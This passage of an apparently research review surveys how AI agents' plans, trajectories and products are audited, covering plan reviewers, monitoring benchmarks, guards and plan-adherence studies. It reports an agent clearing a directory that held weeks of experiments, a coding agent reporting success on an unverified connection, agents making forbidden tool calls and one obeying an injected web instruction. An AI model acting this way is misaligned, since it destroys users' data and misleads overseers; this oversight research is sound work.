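To test Safiron, Huang and colleagues built Pre-Exec Bench, a set of 1,001 harmless plans and 671 risky ones. Eight language models wrote the plans and inserted the risks, and three human reviewers had to approve each pair of plans. Safiron caught 97% of the risky plans. Huang and colleagues call this figure "harmful detection precision", but it is a detection rate. They do not report a false alarm rate, but Safiron's overall accuracy of 94.9% implies one of about 7%. Safiron judged about 1,587 of the 1,672 plans correctly, 653 of them risky and 934 harmless, so it wrongly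 flagged about 67 harmless plans.

The same calculation for some of the general-purpose models in the test gives very different results:

| Reviewer | Risky plans caught | Harmless plans flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Safiron | 97% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60% | 31% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 79% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 82% | 54% |
| GPT-5 | 99% | 95% |

Members of the public in He's experiment trusted plans too readily, while GPT-5 made the opposite mistake. It caught nearly every risky plan by flagging nearly every plan, so its warnings were almost as uninformative as the participants' trust. Newer models may do better, and a different prompt might also have made GPT-5 flag fewer plans.

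Safiron's rates would be useful if they held up outside the test. In a batch of 200 migration plans, 20 of them faulty, it would catch 19 or 20 of the faulty ones and raise about 12 false alarms. But Pre-Exec Bench contains two risky plans for every three harmless ones, and at most companies a far smaller share of plans would be risky. If one plan in a hundred were risky, only about one in eight of Safiron's warnings would be justified. Whoever received a warning would also have to work out what was wrong, and Safiron named the correct type of risk for only 65% of the risky plans it caught.

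The plans in the test are artificial and probably favour Safiron. The same four methods produced the risks in its training examples and in the benchmark, so Safiron had been trained on the kind of fault in the test, while the general-purpose models had not. To keep the test from being too easy, Huang and colleagues used several models to write the benchmark, and human reviewers removed plans that looked too much alike.

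In *DRAFT*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) used Huang's synthetic data to test their method for training safety classifiers. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, judged 61% of the examples correctly without special training and 92% with it. The gain was similar on a set of examples labelled by people, so training can help with more than purely synthetic plans. Neither result shows how well a trained model would detect kinds of faults that were absent from its training.

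One such fault is an omission. All four methods change or add actions, and none simply leaves one out. Safiron's score is therefore little evidence of whether it would notice, for example, that a migration plan had no backup.

*HASTE* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, October 2026) compared several ways to protect agents, including Safiron. It measured what the agents did on two other benchmarks and did not repeat Huang's test. On Agent-SafetyBench, the source of many of the situations and tools in Pre-Exec Bench, agents acted unsafely in 51% of tasks without protection and 41% with Safiron, averaged over four models. But among the tasks that an agent could complete safely, Safiron also lowered the share that agents completed both safely and helpfully, from 45% to 37%.

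Safiron did better on STAC, a set of attacks that link harmless-looking tool calls into a harmful sequence. Unsafe runs fell from 65% to 36%, averaged over three models. A reviewer that considers several actions together has an advantage here, since no single call looks dangerous.

These results are consistent with the 97% detection rate, because an agent can act unsafely without writing a visibly risky plan. But a company that installed Safiron would care about how many unsafe actions it prevented, which was only about a fifth on Agent-SafetyBench.

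### Giving the reviewer more than the plan

He and colleagues suggest two ways to help people review plans. One is to show each step alongside the action the agent expects to take. In the currency task, a participant would then have seen one transaction listed beside a step that called for two. The other is to let the agent carry out the whole plan in a simulation first, so that the person can review the plan and its results together. Dhanorkar and colleagues make a similar recommendation for coding agents, which could preview each proposed subtask and its likely cost. These suggestions would give the reviewer some evidence about execution and leave less to predict, but neither group tested them.

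He's experiment, in which participants judged both plans and executions, offers some support for this idea. Their trust in the execution matched the correctness of the result in 64% of cases, compared with 50% for the plans. In the currency task, the agent made one exchange when the user had asked for two. Only 11% of the group with no control over the agent had distrusted the plan, but 48% distrusted the execution. About half still missed the error, and most misjudged the trip to Japan, even though the wrong itinerary was visible.

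Getting better evidence can take far longer than reading a plan. The reviewers in Si's second panel spent about 52 minutes on each review, but only after a researcher had spent 103 hours on the project. The first panel could not have learned whether the methods worked by reading more. A trial of the database migration would take much less time. The agent could copy 10,000 customer records into a test database in a few minutes, and the manager could then read the six steps alongside a list of the names that the new database had cut short.

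## How well a record of execution can be audited

A trial run gives the manager a little execution to examine, and the real migration gives an auditor much more. The auditor can look at the trajectory, the product or the resulting state. The product is what the company asked for, in this case a working new database. The resulting state is everything the agent left behind, including the product, the old server, the backups, temporary files and access settings.

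### The trajectory, the product and the state

An auditor checks a trajectory by reading it, so the work grows with the number of calls. Judging one call often requires remembering an earlier one. For example, whether it was safe to delete a table at call 310 may depend on whether the comparison at call 290 covered that table. A trajectory can also omit what happened. If the agent runs a script of its own, the log may show only one command and the word "done", even if the script changed 10,000 records.

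An auditor can often check a product without looking at how the agent made it. They can count the rows in the new database, open a few customers' records and see whether the applications work. The difficulty depends mainly on how precisely the company can say what it wants. It is easy to check whether the new database contains every order, but hard to check whether the new structure will be easy to maintain.

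An auditor checks the state by querying the systems directly, which lets them observe the actual effects instead of predicting them. But each query covers only one question, and the auditor has to think to ask it. The trajectory helps by showing which systems the agent touched.

### Comparing a product with its instructions

In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested language models as auditors of both products and trajectories. Their benchmark, AgentMonBench, appeared that October and has three parts with 100 examples each. In two parts, a model examines a finished software repository and the document describing it. In the third, it reads the record of a real coding session.

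The first two parts are called SpecGAP and SilentSwap. For SpecGAP, Sun and colleagues deleted 484 requirements from the documents but left the code unchanged, so it contained choices that the documents no longer specified. One deleted requirement was a rule for scoring unanswered questions, and the choice of rule could reverse a ranking of AI models. The auditor has to find these choices, cite the code and propose a question for the user.

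For SilentSwap, Sun and colleagues left the documents alone and made five changes to the code of each repository, 500 in all. Every change contradicts the document, but the repository's existing tests still pass. One change makes a program accept answers with a similar meaning when it should accept only exact matches. They also wrote a new test for each change, which had to pass on the original code and fail on the changed code. They repeated this check with the other four changes present, to make sure each test detected the right change.

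The third part, FeedbackTrace, uses sessions in which a user objected to something the agent had done. The record stops just before the objection, and the auditor has to identify the decision the user objected to and cite one or two pieces of evidence. In one example, the agent's cleanup puts at risk saved data that the user wanted to keep.

Sun and colleagues score each part in three ways, always from 0 to 1:

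| Part | Measure | How an auditor earns points |
|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | Semantic F1 | Finds the missing requirements without reporting others |
| SpecGAP | Question quality | Proposes questions that would settle the gaps it found |
| SpecGAP | Localization F1 | Cites the right files, functions and lines |
| SilentSwap | Change correctness | Explains all five changes (1 point) or four (0.5) |
| SilentSwap | Localization correctness | Locates all five changes (1 point), or three or four (0.5) |
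| SilentSwap | Localization score | Cites lines that overlap with the changed lines |
| FeedbackTrace | Verification point alignment | Identifies the disputed decision fully (1 point) or partly (0.5) |
| FeedbackTrace | Evidence support score | Cites evidence that proves the point (1 point) or merely supports it (0.5) |
| FeedbackTrace | Evidence hit rate | Cites at least one piece of the reference evidence |

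Semantic F1 combines precision and recall. Suppose a document lacks five requirements and an auditor reports ten, of which two match fully (1 point each) and two partly (0.5 each). The auditor earns 3 points, so its precision is 3/10 = 0.3 and its recall is 3/5 = 0.6. Its semantic F1 is 2 × 0.3 × 0.6 / (0.3 + 0.6) = 0.4. Change correctness is much stricter, since an auditor that explains three of the five changes in every repository scores zero.

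A program computes localization F1, the localization score and the evidence hit rate. Two language models grade the other six measures, and Sun and colleagues average their marks. These are the results for six of the eight models, first with the original material and then with the same material organized into a "behavior graph":

| Model | Semantic F1 | Change correctness | Verification point alignment |
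|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 0.49 → 0.56 | 0.69 → 0.73 | 0.42 → 0.51 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.48 → 0.53 | 0.68 → 0.71 | 0.44 → 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.46 → 0.51 | 0.60 → 0.60 | 0.48 → 0.49 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.28 → 0.39 | 0.58 → 0.60 | 0.51 → 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.33 → 0.33 | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.38 → 0.48 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.12 → 0.22 | 0.14 → 0.16 | 0.26 → 0.28 |

Kimi K3's average of 0.73, the best result on SilentSwap, is better than it looks. To reach it, the model must have explained at least four of the five changes in roughly three quarters of the repositories or more, and the existing tests had missed all of them. The instructions did tell the models that there were exactly five changes, which a real auditor would not know. But Sun and colleagues ran all the models with reasoning switched off or set low, so they might do better with more reasoning.

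### What the behavior graph changed

A program builds the graph without using a language model. It divides the material into pieces, labels each with its source, and joins the pieces that belong to the same activity. An activity in a session consists of a request, the agent's actions and its response, while one in a repository consists of a condition, an operation and a result. The program then groups related activities, records the links between groups and presents them to the auditor, which still makes the judgement.

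The graph more reliably helped the models find evidence than understand it. All three measures computed by a program rose for all eight models. GPT-5.6 Sol's localization score, for example, rose from 0.46 to 0.67, but its explanations of the changes did not improve.

Longer records were harder to audit. Sun and colleagues sorted the sessions by length and averaged the results of three models. Without the graph, the evidence hit rate fell from 0.67 for the shortest third of sessions, typically about 9,500 tokens (words or pieces of words), to 0.42 for the longest third, typically about 86,000 tokens. The graph raised the rate for the longest third to 0.53. The migration's 100,000-word trajectory would be longer than most of these sessions.

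However, length does not explain every failure. Sun and colleagues examined the failures of three models that used the graph. In every failed FeedbackTrace session, and in most failures on the other two parts, the material the model received included the reference evidence. In these cases the models misjudged evidence they had, much as some human reviewers misjudged short plans.

A separate experiment measured false alarms. It used 50 examples from each part that contained something the user should know about and 50 that did not. The results with the graph were:

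| Model | Part | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | SpecGAP | 84% | 20% |
| Kimi K3 | SilentSwap | 88% | 22% |
| Kimi K3 | FeedbackTrace | 58% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | SpecGAP | 80% | 16% |
| GLM-5.3 | SilentSwap | 76% | 12% |
| GLM-5.3 | FeedbackTrace | 54% | 16% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | SpecGAP | 76% | 22% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | SilentSwap | 86% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | FeedbackTrace | 94% | 84% |

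Luna flagged nearly every session, the same mistake that GPT-5 made with plans in Huang's test. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 did much better on the two parts with products than on sessions, perhaps partly because a document gives the auditor something definite to compare the code with, while the auditor of a session has to work out what the user would object to. Even the better rates would create a lot of work. If 20 of 200 repositories contained hidden changes, Kimi K3 would flag about 18 of those, along with 40 sound ones.

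### Finding the step where a run went wrong

An auditor who rejects a run usually wants to know where it went wrong, so that someone can repair it. Early results were poor. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) labelled 841 errors in 148 trajectories, and the best model of the time named both the type and the location correctly in only 11% of cases. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a collection of failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), the best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases but the decisive step in only 14.2%.

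The decisive step is the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which agents compare two film rankings. One agent retrieves the right table at step 12, another overlooks a film in it at step 16, and the wrong count appears at step 19. The paper's system, also called DeFA, records which steps used the results of earlier ones and traces suspicious steps backwards and forwards. It found the decisive step in up to 52.7% of the Who&When logs, while the same models found it in 15% to 18% when they read each log in one pass.

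Finding the exact step is hard, and an approximate location is often good enough. Models that read the log in one pass came within three steps of the mistake in 61% to 73% of cases, about as often as DeFA. In those cases, an engineer could find the fault by reading at most seven steps. Both approaches found the exact step more often on Who&When Pro, where the errors were planted. DeFA found it in up to 80.3% of cases there and one-pass reading in about 70%, so tests with planted errors may overstate auditors' accuracy.

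Long runs remain difficult to audit. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,140 failed runs in which the original mistake typically came 48 steps before the end. Using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the best existing method found the exact step in 13.2% of the runs, and the paper's own method found it in 24.1%.

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, had people mark the first mistake in software, computer-use and science runs of up to 200 steps, then tested whether six leading models could find it. The best scores were 26.8% on software runs and 32.3% on computer-use runs. The models were better at telling whether a run had failed at all, but each either flagged too many good runs or missed too many failures. Rahman and colleagues also trained a small model, Scout, which located mistakes more accurately than the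 six much larger models, so targeted training can make up for some of the difference in size.

How an auditor reads the record can matter as much as which model reads it. Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, gave GPT-5.4 the TRAIL trajectories in two ways. When it read a whole trajectory at once, 29% of the errors it reported on web research tasks were in places that human annotators had marked, and only 7% on software tasks. When it judged each model call and tool call separately, with added checks on the run as a whole, these figures rose to 82% and 86%. About 23% of the software trajectories were too long for it to read whole.

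Madvil and colleagues work for Deepchecks, a company that sells evaluation tools. Their measure counts only the errors a system reports, so errors it misses do not lower the score. They also found that TRAIL's labels were inconsistent. For the same faulty command, annotators sometimes marked the model's request and sometimes the tool's response. Some of the low scores may therefore come from disagreement about where to put the label.

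### Guards for actions and whole runs

A guard is a model that looks for unsafe behaviour, such as leaking data, and can often block it. Many earlier guards judged only the last message in a conversation. *AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, points out that an agent can do harm halfway through a run and still finish with a harmless reply. Its guard reads the record of the whole run and identifies where the risk came from, how the agent went wrong and what harm could result. For example, an agent might obey an instruction hidden in a web page, open a file without permission and expose a customer's address.

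Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *StepGuard*, trained a small guard that can judge either a finished trajectory or a single action before it runs. A check on a single action still involves prediction, but only one step ahead and with the real results of all the earlier steps available. Average accuracy on their tests was:

| Guard | Whole trajectories | Single actions |
|---|---|---|
| StepGuard | 83.0% | 84.8% |
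| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% | 81.3% |
| AgentDoG (4B version) | 74.1% | 52.5% |
| Safiron | 56.4% | 65.3% |

Safiron, the plan reviewer that scored 94.9% on its own benchmark, did much worse here, which suggests that skill at judging plans does not automatically carry over to judging execution. StepGuard's accuracy on ATBench, one of the trajectory tests, was only 71.2%, even though it had the advantage of training examples that Zheng and colleagues generated from the same risk categories.

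When StepGuard guarded live agents on two benchmarks of attacks, it reduced the attacks' average success rate by 77.3%, while the agents' success at their ordinary tasks fell by only 2.8 percentage points. A guard of this kind might have stopped the single call that deleted the PocketOS database, because it checks each call before the agent makes it.

Some harm is visible only across many steps. *TRACE* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes cases in which the evidence is rare, appears long after its cause, or consists of steps that are harmless separately and dangerous together. Its guard, also called TRACE, compresses the whole trajectory into a short numerical summary, then rereads the original with the summary as a guide. As the texts in one test grew to more than 8,000 words, TRACE's score fell from about 79% to 76%. The score of a guard that updated its notes as it read fell from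 about 78% to 55%, probably because it had to select what to keep before reading the later steps that showed what mattered. But 8,000 words is less than a tenth of the migration's trajectory, and nobody can read TRACE's numerical summary to see why it reached its verdict.

### Checking a product without reading the trajectory

These results support the view that trajectories are hard to audit, but some products of execution are easy to check even if nobody can follow how the agent made them. For example, before the agent starts, the company can write a test that compares every row in the new database with the original. The test takes the same effort whether the agent made 400 calls or 4,000.

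In SilentSwap, all 500 changes passed the existing tests, so a passing result did not show the user whether behaviour had changed. But each change failed a test that Sun and colleagues wrote for it, so tests could detect these faults, though the existing ones did not check for them.

A test can also pass for the wrong reason. In one of five demonstrations by Sun and colleagues, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had to check a live connection to an outside service. All four checks passed, and the agent reported success, but the program had reused a stored response and never contacted the service. In a second run, with a review system based on the behavior graph, the agent noticed this and reported that the connection was still unverified. Sun and colleagues ran each demonstration once with the review system and once without it, so the results are only illustrative.

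A test covers only the inputs that someone tries, whereas a mathematical proof can cover every possible input. If the author writes the proof in a formal language, a program can check that each step follows from the earlier ones. This resembles the mechanical check of a classical plan, but it applies to the finished code. The check does not depend on the author's honesty or skill, so the user would not have to read an agent's failed attempts, though it might make a thousand before it finds a proof.

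Such proofs can take a lot of work. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took experts 20 person-years. But if an agent can write the proof along with the code, the user can rely on the proof without reading the agent's plan or trajectory. For work of this kind, checking the product may be more practical than reviewing the plan.

### What a passing check leaves out

The user still has to read what the agent proved. Suppose the migration agent proves that its copying script cannot crash with a memory error on any batch of up to 10,000 records. The proof does not cover larger batches or show that the script copies the records correctly. It also applies only to the version the agent analyzed, so a company running an older version may still have bugs that the agent has since fixed.

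Even a perfect proof that the work meets a requirement can be worthless if the requirement is badly stated. Suppose the company requires every record in the new database to match a record in the old one. An empty database meets this requirement because it has no records that fail to match, so the company also has to require every old record to appear in the new database. An agent could still meet both requirements by deleting the same thousand customers from both databases, unless the company compares the result with a copy made before the work began. Noticing these gaps takes the same kind of judgement as reviewing a plan, although the reviewer is judging a description of the result instead of a list of steps.

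Tests and proofs about a product also don't cover what else the agent did while making it. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space while building a software project. It cleared the largest directory it could find, finished the project and passed the final check. The directory held the only copy of a long-running experiment, so clearing it destroyed weeks of computation. No test of the finished project could have revealed this. An auditor would have had to look for the missing directory or read the step where the agent cleared it.

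## Whether agents do what their plans say

Some of the developers in Dhanorkar's study check the plan instead of the code, which works only if the agent followed the plan. In 2026, researchers used several methods to measure how often agents follow their plans, and got very different results. In one study, hardly any runs with long plans completed every step in order. In another, one of the strongest current models kept to its plan in every action that reviewers sampled. The studies used different models and different definitions of following a plan.

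### How to compare a run with its plan

Plan adherence is the degree to which an agent's actions match its declared steps and their order. To measure it, a person or a program tries to match each action in the trajectory to a planned step. They can then identify deviations, which are actions that the plan did not contain or planned steps that the agent skipped, changed or reordered.

The matching is the difficult part, as it was with hierarchical plans, because one action may fit several steps. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, avoided most of this difficulty by using broad phases that a program can recognise. They studied SWE-agent, software that lets a language model fix reported bugs in real programs. Its standard instructions contain a plan with four phases:

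1. Navigation: find and read the relevant code.
2. Reproduction: write a new test that fails because of the bug.
3. Patch: edit the code to fix the bug.
4. Validation: run new tests to check the fix.

A program labels each action by simple rules. For example, opening a file counts as navigation. A new test counts as reproduction if the agent has not yet edited the application, and as validation if it has. Two of the researchers labelled 320 actions by hand, and their labels matched the program's almost perfectly.

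Liu and colleagues then give each run three scores between 0 and 1:

- coverage = planned phases that occurred / all planned phases
- order = longest series of phases in the planned order / all planned phases
- fidelity = planned phases / (planned phases + kinds of unplanned phase)

The order score uses a standard calculation called the longest increasing subsequence. In one example, the agent wrote and ran tests before it had read the code. The planned order was navigation, reproduction, patch and validation, and these steps first occurred at positions 5, 1, 8 and 10 in the run. The longest series that rises from left to right, skipping numbers where necessary, contains three of the four positions (1, 8, 10), so the order score is 3/4.

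The overall score is the geometric mean of the three:

overall = (coverage × order × fidelity)<sup>1/3</sup>

In another example, the agent read the code, edited it and stopped, without writing any tests. The two runs score as follows:

| Run | Coverage | Order | Fidelity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested before reading the code | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.91 |
| Skipped reproduction and validation | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.63 |

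Both agents failed to fix the bug, so 0.91 is less reassuring than it looks. The second agent also loses marks twice for not completing two of its four planned phases. It completed the other two in the right order, but the order score divides by all four, so the missing phases lower that score too.

Fidelity counts each kind of unplanned phase once, so an agent that adds one kind of unplanned work to a four-phase plan scores 4/5 whether it did that work once or fifty times. An action that fits the general description of a planned phase does not lower the score. For example, if the migration agent copied the customer records to the new database and also to a public server, a program that labelled both actions "copying" would give it full marks.

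### Coding agents with a ready-made plan

Liu and colleagues analysed 21,120 trajectories from four models: GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small. Most of the bugs came from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real bug reports. The agents worked under eight settings:

- the standard plan
- no plan
- the standard plan without reproduction
- the standard plan without validation
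- the standard plan with the project's existing tests added at the start and end
- the standard plan with a written summary added at the end
- the standard plan with the patch moved before reproduction
- the standard plan, repeated every five steps as a reminder

The models deviated from the standard plan in different ways. Devstral-small went through the phases in order but added a lot of unplanned work, such as running existing tests. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproduction on easy bugs and followed the plan more closely on hard ones. DeepSeek-V3 did almost nothing outside the plan, but it often skipped phases or did them out of order. DeepSeek-R1 adhered to the plan least.

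Agents sometimes appear to follow a plan when they are only doing what they would have done out of habit. With no plan, most of Devstral-small's runs still went through the four phases, while the two DeepSeek models mostly read the code, patched it and stopped. A high adherence score therefore doesn't prove that the plan caused the agent's behaviour. Habit also caused deviations, as when Devstral-small wrote the reproduction test before the patch even though the plan put the patch first.

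All four models fixed fewer bugs without the plan. Repeating the plan every five steps helped every model fix more bugs, but it clearly improved adherence only for DeepSeek-V3. Under the standard plan, Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1 had significantly higher adherence in successful runs than in failed ones. For DeepSeek-V3, the difference could easily have been due to chance. GPT-5 mini had slightly higher adherence in failed runs, probably because it followed the plan more closely on bugs that were harder to fix.

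An incomplete plan could be worse than none. GPT-5 mini normally checks its patches and improves them, but it fixed far fewer bugs when the plan left out validation. Likewise, if the migration plan does not include a comparison of the two databases, the agent may skip one that it would have made without a plan.

Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark whose problems are less likely to have appeared in the models' training data. Average adherence was 13% lower. In many runs, the agent used up its effort on reading and patching and never reached validation. This result rests on only 31 problems, because they kept only those that at least one of the models could solve with the standard plan. It also doesn't show how much of the drop was due to difficulty and how much to unfamiliarity.

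SWE-agent's developers, not the agents, wrote the plan in this study, and the agents received the same one for every bug. The results show how well agents follow a standing instruction, which may differ from how well they follow a plan they have just written for the task at hand.

### When a deviation is sensible

Without a plan, each model fixed between 11 and 34 bugs that it had failed to fix with the standard plan. Many of these were luck, since the same agent can succeed on one run and fail on the next. After Liu and colleagues excluded bugs with inconsistent results, between 4 and 16 remained for each model. In the cases they inspected, the agent followed the plan's instruction to reproduce the bug but wrote a faulty test, then kept changing the code and failing that test. Without the plan, the same model skipped the test and wrote a correct patch, though it may have memorized the answer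 in training.

An agent that abandoned its bad test would have scored lower on adherence but might have fixed the bug. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend using adherence as a warning signal during a run, not as a score to maximise.

The migration agent could face a similar choice if it reaches the second step and finds that the disk is too small for a backup. If it keeps strictly to the plan, it has to stop. It could instead save the backup to another server, which might be a good solution or might put customer records somewhere the company does not allow them. Someone should review this deviation, because nobody considered the other server when approving the plan.

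### Plans that agents write themselves

In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents follow their own plans. They used three open models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, and four benchmarks. ALFWorld is a text simulation of household tasks, Mind2Web and WebArena involve using websites, and SWE-bench Verified involves fixing software bugs.

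Each model worked under three conditions. In the first it had no declared plan and used an ordinary ReAct loop. In the second it chose a type of plan and wrote one, then worked through the same loop with the plan in view. In the third it chose a type of plan, and a program passed the task to an executor built for that type. There were four types:

- predefined: a fixed list of steps that the agent never revises
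- sequential: one step at a time, with the remaining steps revised after each result
- hierarchical: subgoals that a coordinating model gives to workers
- search: several candidate plans, each tried from a fresh start, after which a judge picks the best run

Oota and colleagues wrote a program to check the runs in the second condition, where nothing forced the agent to follow its plan. The program matches the planned steps to the agent's actions and passes a run only if every step it can check appears in the declared order. In one household task, the agent planned to go to the countertop, take a mug, clean it at the sink and put it in the coffee machine. It had to visit two countertops to find the mug, but the program allows extra actions, so this run meets the requirement.

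The ranges below cover the three models and show the share of runs that passed:

| Benchmark | All plans | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps | Over 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 22–27% | 37–50% | 5–21% | 0–1% | 0% |
| Mind2Web | 28–45% | 25–39% | 13–31% | 9–13% | 4–11% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 12–25% | 13–26% | 4–16% | 6–21% | 0–4% |
| WebArena | 42–68% | 59–69% | 40–64% | 18–52% | 5–33% |

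Oota and colleagues give a range of 22% to 45% for the first three benchmarks, which leaves out Gemma's 12% on SWE-bench. Agents did better on WebArena, but one of the three models still failed the check in most of its runs.

Longer plans fail more often partly because one missing step fails the whole run. If an agent has an 80% chance of carrying out each step in its proper place, however long the plan is, it will complete a five-step plan correctly 33% of the time and a ten-step plan 11% of the time. ALFWorld's results fall faster than that, so longer plans may cause additional problems. The agents were also limited to 24 actions per task, which may have ended some runs before the last planned step.

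The check is unreliable. Two people judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs and agreed on only 71. Their kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.35. The program's kappa with each of them was about the same, at 0.31 and 0.34. If people often can't agree on whether an agent followed its plan, the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the fall with length is too large and consistent to dismiss.

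Poor detection can also make it look as if agents deviated when they didn't. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) compared agents' stated decisions with their next actions. For Haiku, a small Anthropic model, the measured mismatch rate was 26.4% when a program extracted the decisions from ordinary prose, but 0.7% when the model marked them with an explicit tag. This is a good reason to have agents label each action with the planned step it belongs to, although agents that almost always carry out the decision they have just stated may still lose track of a plan with many steps.

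### A pass does not rule out extra actions

Oota and colleagues' program ignores extra actions, which is a more serious limitation for safety. This is reasonable when an agent is looking for a mug, because no plan can list every countertop the agent might search. But a migration agent could complete all six steps in order, delete an unrelated database between the fourth and the fifth, and still pass. A pass therefore shows that the agent did what it had planned, but doesn't rule out unapproved actions.

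*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) checks for the unapproved actions directly. Each of its 648 tasks lists tool calls that would exceed the agent's permission. Eight models attempted each task four times, and on the average task 33.7% of attempts succeeded without making any of the forbidden calls. The other attempts include ordinary failures as well as violations, so their share is not the violation rate. On 86% of the tasks, at least one attempt succeeded within the rules, so the rules rarely made a task impossible.

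### Whether following the plan improves results

The executors in Oota and colleagues' third condition follow the declared type of plan by design. These are the success rates for DeepSeek-V4-Flash:

| How the agent worked | ALFWorld | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| No declared plan | 44% | 38% |
| Plan in view, ordinary loop | 48% | 36% |
| Predefined executor | 56% | 37% |
| Sequential executor | 63% | 40% |
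| Hierarchical executor | 84% | 44% |
| Search executor | 92% | 40% |
| Executor for the type the model chose | 72% | 42% |

Giving the agent a plan and trusting it to follow the plan made little difference on ALFWorld or SWE-bench. With the best executor for each benchmark, success rose from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld and from 36% to 44% on SWE-bench, but nobody would know in advance which executor would be best. When the model chose the type of plan itself, it succeeded on 72% of ALFWorld tasks, and there was no reliable sign that it matched the type of plan to the task.

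The search executor also tried about three plans per task, an advantage unrelated to adherence. To allow for this, Oota and colleagues gave the ordinary loop three independent attempts and the same judge. Search was still ahead on ALFWorld by 12 to 38 percentage points, depending on the model. The hierarchical executor reached 84% without competing attempts, so retries do not fully explain the results. But the search method has to start afresh for every attempt, which is easy in a simulated kitchen but impossible with a live database unless the company has made a copy.

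The predefined executor follows its plan most strictly, but it improved least on the ordinary loop. Much of the other executors' improvement may therefore come from dividing up the work, revising the plan or trying alternatives, rather than from following the plan more strictly. An executor can also keep the steps in order without finishing them. On ALFWorld, the hierarchical executor completed its whole plan in only 30% to 41% of tasks.

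Good plans also did not reliably lead to success. A separate model graded the ALFWorld plans from 0 to 3 without seeing the executions. The grades barely correlated with success on individual tasks, with coefficients between −0.06 and 0.18. DeepSeek's plans for the ordinary loop averaged 2.84, yet just under half of those runs succeeded. A company that used these grades to decide which runs to audit would do little better than choosing at random.

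### What a plan controls and what it leaves to defaults

Agents often fail to complete a long list of steps, but a plan can have a very strong effect on a single choice. In *The Default Trap*, Li, Ning and Kong (2026) wrote pairs of plans that differed only in which of two pieces of information the agent should look up first. In one pair, about hotels, one plan prioritised ratings and the other prices. Both lookups were harmless and useful, so the agent could reasonably start with either.

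Li and colleagues gave these plans to GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.4 mini in 160 tasks involving online shopping, airline bookings and office applications. They recorded which item the agent looked up first, and also ran the agents on each task without a plan. Switching the priority moved the agents' choices by 60 to 99 percentage points, depending on the model and the type of task.

Removing the plan often had a much smaller effect. In the shopping tasks, Luna chose item A 91% of the time when the plan favoured A, 85% with no plan, and 0.3% when the plan favoured B. Luna followed the plan closely, but the plan for A matched what it would have done anyway, so someone who compared only the first two figures would wrongly conclude that it hardly used the plan. Li and colleagues call this mistake the default trap.

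To find out where the default came from, they reversed the list of orders or reservations in shopping and airline tasks that had one, and changed nothing else in the tasks. They also added a third model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. Without a plan, the share of runs in which an agent chose the record originally listed first fell by 63 to 98 percentage points. For Luna in the shopping tasks, it fell from 97% to zero. The agents had mostly been picking whichever record was at the top. When the plan named a record, the order of the list made almost no difference, and switching the plan's priority moved choices by 97 to 100 percentage points.

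A plan can therefore strongly control the choices it covers while leaving the others to defaults that nobody has reviewed. Under the migration plan, the agent copies the records in batches, but the plan does not specify which table comes first. The agent might start at the top of the list. That is fine unless the new database rejects orders whose customers it does not yet contain, in which case the result depends on whether "customers" is listed before "orders". A reviewer who cares which table comes first has to specify it in the plan.

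The plan in the experiment was easy to follow because the agents had it in view, the choice came early, and either option was acceptable. Other instructions go against stronger habits. *Harness-IF* (2026) tested 12 models on rules for coding agents and found that all of them followed rules less often when the rules went against the model's defaults. The average gap was 5.8 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the 12, followed 86% of all rules and 79% of those that went against its defaults.

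A plan that controls an agent's choice doesn't necessarily improve the result. In a further 1,080 runs, Li and colleagues let the agents finish their tasks. The plans still determined most first choices in the shopping and airline tasks, but success rates in those tasks were between 7 percentage points lower and 5 points higher than without a plan, and all of these differences could have been due to chance.

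### Why agents deviate

Training habits and unstated defaults account for some deviations. The growing length of the trajectory may cause others by weakening the plan's influence. An agent receives its plan near the start, and by the two-hundredth call it has also read thousands of lines of results and error messages. Liu and colleagues suspected this, so they tried reminders.

In *Plans Fade Fast*, Mehta and Datta (2026) looked for the effect inside the models. They replayed completed runs with and without the exchange in which the agent wrote its plan, and compared the model's internal activations just before each action. Their measure is 0 when the activations point in the same direction. In Llama-3.1-70B, the difference was 0.45 before the first action after the plan and 0.11 before the second. A smaller Llama model showed a similar drop.

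This does not prove that the models forgot their plans. After the first action, both versions of the replay contain that action and the reasoning behind it, which already reflect the plan, so the versions become more alike. In a smaller set of runs with Qwen3-32B, the difference instead grew over time.

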